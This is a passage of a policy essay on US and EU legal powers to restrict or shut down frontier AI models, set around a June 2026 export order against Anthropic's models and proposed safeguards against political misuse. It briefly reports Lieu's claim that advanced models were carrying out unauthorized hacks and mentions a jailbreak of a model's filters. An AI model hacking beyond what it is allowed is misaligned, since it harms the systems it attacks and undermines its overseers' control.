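| Largest fine for violating the emergency provisions | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are also crimes |

A company that feared political misuse would prefer the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An order under it must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the risk passes. A developer that fixed its model after three weeks would therefore have a legal claim to have the order lifted. Officials also have less freedom to change what the bill covers. They can raise its thresholds but not lower them, and no change can take effect for at least 180 days.

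The bill would also let the government act on some dangers earlier. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are higher than Lieu's, but the harm need not have happened yet. Officials would have to predict it, which makes their finding less certain. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and in an urgent case the Secretary can issue it without warning the company first. A hostile official could take a model offline for 45 days on that basis, though the company could demand a hearing in the meantime.

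The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which federal officials could restrict a frontier model *because of* an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a serious attempt to stop them from switching to whichever law requires the least evidence, but they could still cite some other ground. In his June letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could call a different danger.

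Anthropic's main defence in June, that other public models could find the same flaws, might also have fared badly under the bill. The FRONTIER Act does not count information that people can get elsewhere, unless the only other sources are general-purpose AI models. Officials could therefore have restricted Fable 5 even if Kimi K2.7 provided identical help, provided they also showed a risk on the scale the bill requires. This has a safety rationale, since otherwise companies could use the existence of one dangerous model to justify another. But officials could also restrict one company while its equally capable rivals stayed online, and Trahan's summary does not mention a duty to treat similar models the same way.

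### Progress in Congress

According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress had to pass his bill this year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks. In September, The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the bill as stalled. By October 19 it had 12 cosponsors in the U.S. House, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and had not received a vote.

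Congress has not agreed on any general framework for AI, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July. The FRONTIER Act has more balanced support, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). But as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from requiring more than federal standards do. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later she had not released new bill text. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

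The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and had apparently not moved by early December. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, and he will help set the House's agenda when they take control in January.

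## Rules that could limit political misuse

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published on June 10, 2026, proposed that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous AI model. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export law against the models of his company, Anthropic. The essay and the framework Anthropic published with it therefore show what the company considered a fair shutdown power before the government used one against it.

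### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them for testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if testing showed that it presented unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but he does not describe any in the essay.

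The details are in the company's Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) would let an agency act after one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The independent evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards working.

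The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing new models until it fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic suggests several protections against misuse. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer that objects should get fast-tracked court review.

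Anthropic calls these "concrete safeguards" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary on its website. They are more concrete than anything in the essay, but Congress could not enact them as written. Anthropic offers them as options that lawmakers can combine, and it does not say how long a temporary measure could last, how fast an expedited review would be or how strong the evidence must be. Its autumn draft bill would leave the decision to federal judges, which suggests that the company has since settled on the court option.

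The rule about evaluators also leaves a gap. An agency that may not judge the risk itself could still judge the evaluator, which Anthropic would allow it to do "qualitatively". An official who wanted to stop a model could decide that its evaluator was not qualified. Anthropic also mentions licensing evaluators in advance, which would be safer because the official would have trouble disqualifying an evaluator after it had cleared a company she disliked.

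### The charge of entrenchment

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, made that accusation in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford the testing, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, and that restrictions on open models would push users of those models towards paying a company such as Anthropic.

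The framework's thresholds largely address the concern about start-ups. The rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A ten-person start-up is unlikely to meet these thresholds. Anthropic does not propose a special rule for open models in either document.

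Part of Miller's objection still holds. An evaluation probably costs a company with $600 million in revenue about as much as it costs Anthropic, so it burdens the smaller company more. A developer also cannot obey an order to restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, which might discourage large companies from publishing models that start-ups build on. Amodei concedes part of the worry about compliance. He writes that if Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little could easily take up 95% of its compliance effort.

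The thresholds protect small companies from political misuse of the law, but if the law covers only a handful of developers, an official can write a rule that sounds general but affects just one of them.

### How other laws let officials act first

The comparison with aviation is more awkward for Amodei than he acknowledges, because the FAA's emergency power is broader than anything Anthropic proposed. To issue an order without notice under 49 U.S.C. § 46105, the head of the FAA only has to be "of the opinion" that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action. Officials have similar powers over food, nuclear materials and the stock market, and the European Commission has a similar power over AI models.

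| Power | What officials must find | Who decides | Time limit on the order | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | An air-safety emergency requires immediate action | FAA Administrator | None | The FAA must begin a proceeding immediately; a court can review the order |
| FAA emergency action against a certificate | Safety requires the action to take effect at once | FAA Administrator | None | A separate board rules on the emergency within 5 days of a request and on the whole appeal within 60 days |
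| Food recall | A reasonable probability that contaminated or mislabelled food will cause serious harm or death | Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | None | Informal hearing within 2 days |
| Immediately effective nuclear order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a violation was wilful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | None | Expedited hearing, with no fixed number of days |
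| Suspension of trading in a security | The public interest and the protection of investors require it | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 business days | Petition to the SEC, then a court |
| Restriction or recall of an AI model in the EU | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None | The developer can respond, normally beforehand; the EU courts can annul the decision |

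**Aviation.** In March 2019, after two crashes in five months, the FAA used its emergency power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, which stayed grounded for 20 months. A pilot or company that loses a certificate can get a faster review. Under *49 USC 44709*, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether there is really an emergency. If the board finds none, it suspends the order while the appeal continues. The board is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact when deciding the appeal.

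Congress added this review in 2000. Pilots' unions and airline groups supported it as a way to provide due process "where now none exists, without compromising aviation safety", according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, 48 hours and five days, but a company would have to send its request to the Secretary who issued the order.

The five-day review is limited. Under the board's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, the judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify immediate action, though the judge may look beyond them. A pilot who disputes the FAA's facts may therefore have to wait for the full hearing. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* tells pilots to surrender the certificate in the meantime.

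Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*, the FDA must first give a food company the chance to act voluntarily. It can order the company to stop distribution only if the company refuses or misses the deadline. The law then requires an informal hearing within two days, but the FDA itself holds the hearing. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal statutes, only the Commissioner can order or cancel a recall. Public notices must identify, when possible, similar products that are unaffected.

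**Nuclear materials.** According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to delay an order's effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The order stays in force while the company challenges it. The company has to start the challenge and present evidence, but the NRC has said that its staff bear the burden of persuading the judges. Under the regulation, the hearing is to be "conducted expeditiously", but it can still be slow. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) concerns Safety Light Corporation, whose licences NRC staff suspended on December 10, 2004. Forty-five days later, the judges refused to lift the immediate suspension.

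The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares with almost no warning, but the suspension expires after ten business days. The commission once got around that limit by issuing consecutive ten-day orders against the same stock for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

**AI models in Europe.** Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition. A court would probably still expect strong evidence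 for a withdrawal, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. It can first discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, but the Commission can act without a warning. Article 93 seems better suited to a slow dispute than to an attack in progress. It also covers only the European market. Since most frontier developers are American, a recall during a trade dispute would look political even if it were justified.

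Five of the six powers have no fixed time limit, and several have loose triggers. Their breadth is probably less dangerous in aviation or food than it would be in AI. Investigators can usually agree whether a part cracked or a batch of lettuce carried bacteria, whereas Anthropic and the White House could not agree whether a jailbreak was serious. A law on AI models has to use stricter procedure to make up for the lack of a common measure of seriousness.

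### The trigger and the written findings

A law that allowed shutdowns only on narrow grounds would keep officials from stopping a model for reasons unrelated to danger. If the law covered only Anthropic's four risks, a president could not cite a chatbot's political answers to justify a shutdown. The limit would not slow officials in an emergency, because Congress would have defined the grounds beforehand, but they could not stop a model that turned out to be dangerous in some other way.

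Officials can get around a narrow trigger for shutdowns by relabelling their complaint. For example, researchers can find a jailbreak in almost any capable model, and an official can call almost any jailbreak a cyber risk. Requiring a minimum level of harm makes this harder. Preventing officials from using other statutes, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, also helps, because an official who cannot meet one law's test will look for another law.

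Written findings make it harder for officials to change their reasons later, or to give one reason in public and another in a letter. They need not delay an order by more than an hour or two. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* (49 U.S.C. § 20104), for example, the Secretary of Transportation can restrict a railway immediately, but only after deciding, based on an inspection, test or investigation, that an unsafe condition is causing an emergency. The order must describe that condition.

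The findings for an AI model could answer the questions that *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests officials address before any order: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that mechanism, and how anyone will verify that it worked. The questions were meant as practical advice, but requiring written answers would also restrain a hostile official, who would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

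Officials could evade the rule by writing the findings after they act. Michael's risk memorandum against Anthropic is dated three days after the president and Hegseth announced their measures. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials to file the findings with a court, under seal if necessary, before the order takes effect. Officials could still fill the findings with vague phrases such as "unacceptable risk", so the rule is weak unless a reviewer can reject findings that contain no facts.

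### An independent assessor and a second approval

An outside technical assessor protects a company from exaggerated claims about its model and protects officials from exaggerated reassurance by the company. How long an assessment takes depends on the question. METR thinks a full investigation of a misbehaving agent could take months, but an assessor looking at a reported jailbreak would need to know only whether the technique works, what it produces and whether other public models produce the same. Anthropic answered the last question for eight models within 18 days, and a prepared team could probably do it in a few days. If the danger were too urgent for that, the assessor could report after a temporary order had taken effect.

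Anthropic's proposals for keeping evaluators independent mainly guard against influence by companies. Anthropic would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, explore paying evaluators from pooled funds, and have government agencies rate them so that companies could not choose a lenient one. A hostile administration could use these ratings to reward evaluators that found what it wanted. Anthropic's idea of assigning highly rated evaluators at random in important cases is better, provided neither the government nor the developer controls the pool of evaluators. Officials could still withhold classified evidence from the evaluator or ignore its report. The law should at least require officials who disagree with the report to explain why in their findings.

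Requiring a second person to approve an order guards against one official's grudge or panic. How much it helps depends on how independently the second person decides. If each of two officials would approve one improper order in five, and they decide independently, both will approve only one in 25. If the second always follows the first, they will still approve one in five. Two cabinet secretaries who serve the same president are probably closer to the second case.

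A judge is more independent and need not be much slower. Federal judges already approve search warrants by telephone, and a judge might have held a short hearing within the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it got in June. But a judge who hears only the government's side will usually agree with it. The court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government, and historically it has approved nearly every application. A judge deciding on a shutdown should therefore hear from the company too, even if only for a few minutes by phone, unless the company is suspected of hiding the danger.

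### Expiry and fast review

Automatic expiry guards against orders that were reasonable at first but remain because they are useful to somebody. It does not slow the initial decision, but it creates a risk that the order will lapse while the model is still dangerous. The 737 MAX needed 20 months of work, and a ten-business-day limit would have returned it to service long before that work was finished. A sensible law would therefore allow renewals, but only if officials show each time that the danger continues and a judge agrees. Without the judge, officials could keep renewing the order indefinitely, as the SEC did.

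Reviewing a shutdown order within days limits the damage an improper order can do, which also makes the threat of one less powerful. The order can stay in force during the review, as in aviation, so the review does not delay the shutdown. It can delay the company's repairs, however, because the engineers who could fix the model may also have to explain it to the reviewer. A hurried reviewer might also lift a justified order.

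The regimes in the table suggest how to write such a rule. It should set a deadline for the hearing in days, as in aviation, because a hearing that only has to be "expeditious" may come after 45 days. The government should bear the burden of persuasion, as NRC staff do. The reviewer should not assume at the outset that the government's facts are correct, since the company will often dispute those facts. The law should also let the reviewer block any new order based on the same evidence, so that officials cannot reissue a losing order with small changes.

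### Equal treatment of comparable models

Under the rules described so far, officials could still issue a well-documented order against one company while ignoring the same problem at another. A duty to treat comparable models alike is meant to prevent this selective enforcement. Anthropic proposes that no developer should benefit or suffer for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluation record or its capabilities in the four risk areas.

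In an emergency, officials could restrict the model they know about first and have an assessor run the same test on its rivals within, say, a week, since testing every rival beforehand would take too long. They would then have to restrict the rivals too, lift the order, or explain why they were treating the companies differently. Restricting several companies would treat them equally but make the disruption worse, and a US agency cannot do much about a Chinese model or published weights.

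As with a selective-enforcement claim in court, the difficulty is deciding whether to compare what a jailbreak produced or whole models. Either comparison can be reasonable, so an official can choose the one that catches the company she wants to target. Congress should choose in advance, or require the assessor to make both comparisons and publish the results. Favouritism towards a friendly company is even harder to detect, because there may be no order to examine. But if every developer has to report incidents and the assessor sees the reports, officials will find it hard to ignore an incident, because the assessor will know about it.

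### Reports to Congress and compensation

Reports to Congress can help expose a pattern of abuse that a single company, which sees only its own order, would miss. For example, they could show that all five orders in a year went to companies whose executives had criticised the president. Reporting causes no delay if officials file the reports after issuing the orders. But the reports need a deadline, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, and they must include requests that officials rejected as well as orders they issued, or no one can compare the treatment of different companies. Officials can still make a report useless by classifying the important parts, and a congressional majority that supports the president may not want to read it.

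Compensation would make the government bear some of the cost of its mistakes. Congress already entitles owners to compensation if a president takes over their communications facilities in wartime. In the earlier example of a model earning $39 million a day, an 18-day shutdown would cost the company $702 million in sales. An official who had to justify that sum to the Treasury might look harder for a milder measure.

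The law should treat a shutdown order as wrongful, and make the government pay for it, only if the order was unjustified on the evidence officials had at the time or if they acted for an improper reason. In the earlier example, a 6% chance of $10 billion in harm was enough to justify a shutdown, even though 94% of the time the harm would not have occurred. If the government had to pay in all those cases, officials would learn to wait even when a shutdown was justified.

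Even a well-drafted compensation scheme may not deter a determined official, because officials do not pay from their own pockets. The government can also require the company to waive its claim as part of a settlement, and a company desperate to get its model back would probably agree. A law could make such waivers invalid. Customers would be harder to compensate than the company because their losses are scattered and difficult to prove.

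### The June 12 order under these rules

The table assumes that each rule had been in force on June 12 and that officials could not avoid it by choosing another statute.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in June |
|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | No order over the jailbreak if the law required harm beyond what other public models could do; little effect if a dangerous capability was enough |
| Written findings | Probably a narrower order |
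| Independent assessor | Probably a narrower or shorter order |
| Second official | None, because several senior officials already agreed |
| Judge's approval | Uncertain |
| Automatic expiry | None if the limit was longer than 18 days |
| Review within days | Possibly an end to the order by June 19 |
| Equal treatment | An explanation of why only Anthropic's models were dangerous, or a wider order |
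| Reports to Congress | None in time |
| Compensation | Perhaps a longer search for a milder measure |

Requiring written findings might have made the most difference for the least trouble. The government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards and suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which only selected organisations could use, and these problems needed different remedies. If Lutnick had had to justify the restrictions on each model separately, he would have found it hard to explain why an approved foreign partner should lose Mythos 5 because of a flaw in Fable 5's filters. He did treat the models separately two weeks later. A requirement to consider milder measures would also have raised the question of Anthropic's foreign staff before they lost access.

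The main technical dispute was whether other models produced the same results, and an assessor could have tested this. If the assessor had confirmed Anthropic's tests, officials would have needed a better argument for restricting Fable 5. They could have argued that a cleverer jailbreak might unlock more of the underlying model's abilities. An honest assessor might have agreed that this was a reason for caution, and the model would then have stayed offline for a while. The safeguards would still have worked, because they are meant to expose bad reasons for an order and will sometimes confirm good ones.

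Under the aviation timetable, Anthropic would have had until June 14 to request a review and would have received an answer within five days, by June 19 at the latest, which is 11 days before Lutnick lifted the controls. But a reviewer who began by assuming that the government's allegations were true, as the aviation judges do, would probably have left the order in place. A ten-business-day limit like the SEC's would have ended the shutdown only a few days earlier, and the 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act would have made no difference.

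The table rests on a large assumption, because a new AI law that did not change export controls would not have stopped Lutnick's letter.

### A president who controls the agencies

Procedural rules work only if someone enforces them, and most of the people who carry out these procedures work for the president. President Trump reportedly approved the June order himself. A critic can reasonably say that a second signature, an agency assessment and a reconsideration by the Secretary add no protection if the president can dictate all three.

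Independent agencies used to be the standard safeguard against political misuse, because Congress gave their members fixed terms so that a president could not easily dismiss them over a decision. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that put these agencies under closer White House supervision and made his and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on the executive branch. Later that year he removed a member of the NTSB and a member of the NRC, two of the bodies in the comparison above that are outside any cabinet department. The Supreme Court allowed removals at several other agencies to take effect while lawsuits over them continued.

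This does not show that either body has decided a case on political grounds, but a board member who knows that the president can dismiss her would find it harder to overturn an order he has approved. A nominally independent AI board modelled on the NTSB would have the same weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's most obvious technical assessor, is even less independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its chief ultimately answers to the secretary who signed the June letter.

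Rules that depend on judges hold up better, because a president cannot dismiss a federal judge. Judges can still defer too much, as the D.C. Circuit arguably did over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Congress could reduce this by telling judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence supports an order, not just whether officials reasonably thought it did. Officials also gain from every delay if a model stays offline until a judge objects. Under Anthropic's proposal for temporary measures, the model would come back after a few days unless a judge had approved the order, so officials would have to produce their evidence quickly. This is probably the most useful protection in the framework.

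Written findings also remain somewhat useful under a president who ignores the spirit of the rules. They did not stop Hegseth from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Judge Lin concluded from the officials' own documents that they had retaliated. An official who has to sign a factual statement for a court, and may have to defend it under oath, has a personal reason to be careful.

None of these rules would force a president to act against a company he favours, as the TikTok case showed. Procedural rules protect a company from a wrongful order much better than they prevent leniency towards a favoured one, because a company whose model is taken offline has a strong reason to sue and a clear right to do so. A rival that complains about leniency would first have to persuade a judge that it had been harmed.

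Strict rules for orders may also make informal pressure more attractive to officials, who can make a phone call without findings or a judge. Congress could require officials to record any request that a company delay, restrict or change a model, and to publish the request after a short period. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed such a request when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials who wanted an improper favour would probably leave it out of the record, so someone who knew about it would have to be willing to report them. Anthropic's framework would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who raise safety concerns. Congress could extend that protection to company staff and civil servants who report that an official has used a safety power to demand something unrelated to safety.
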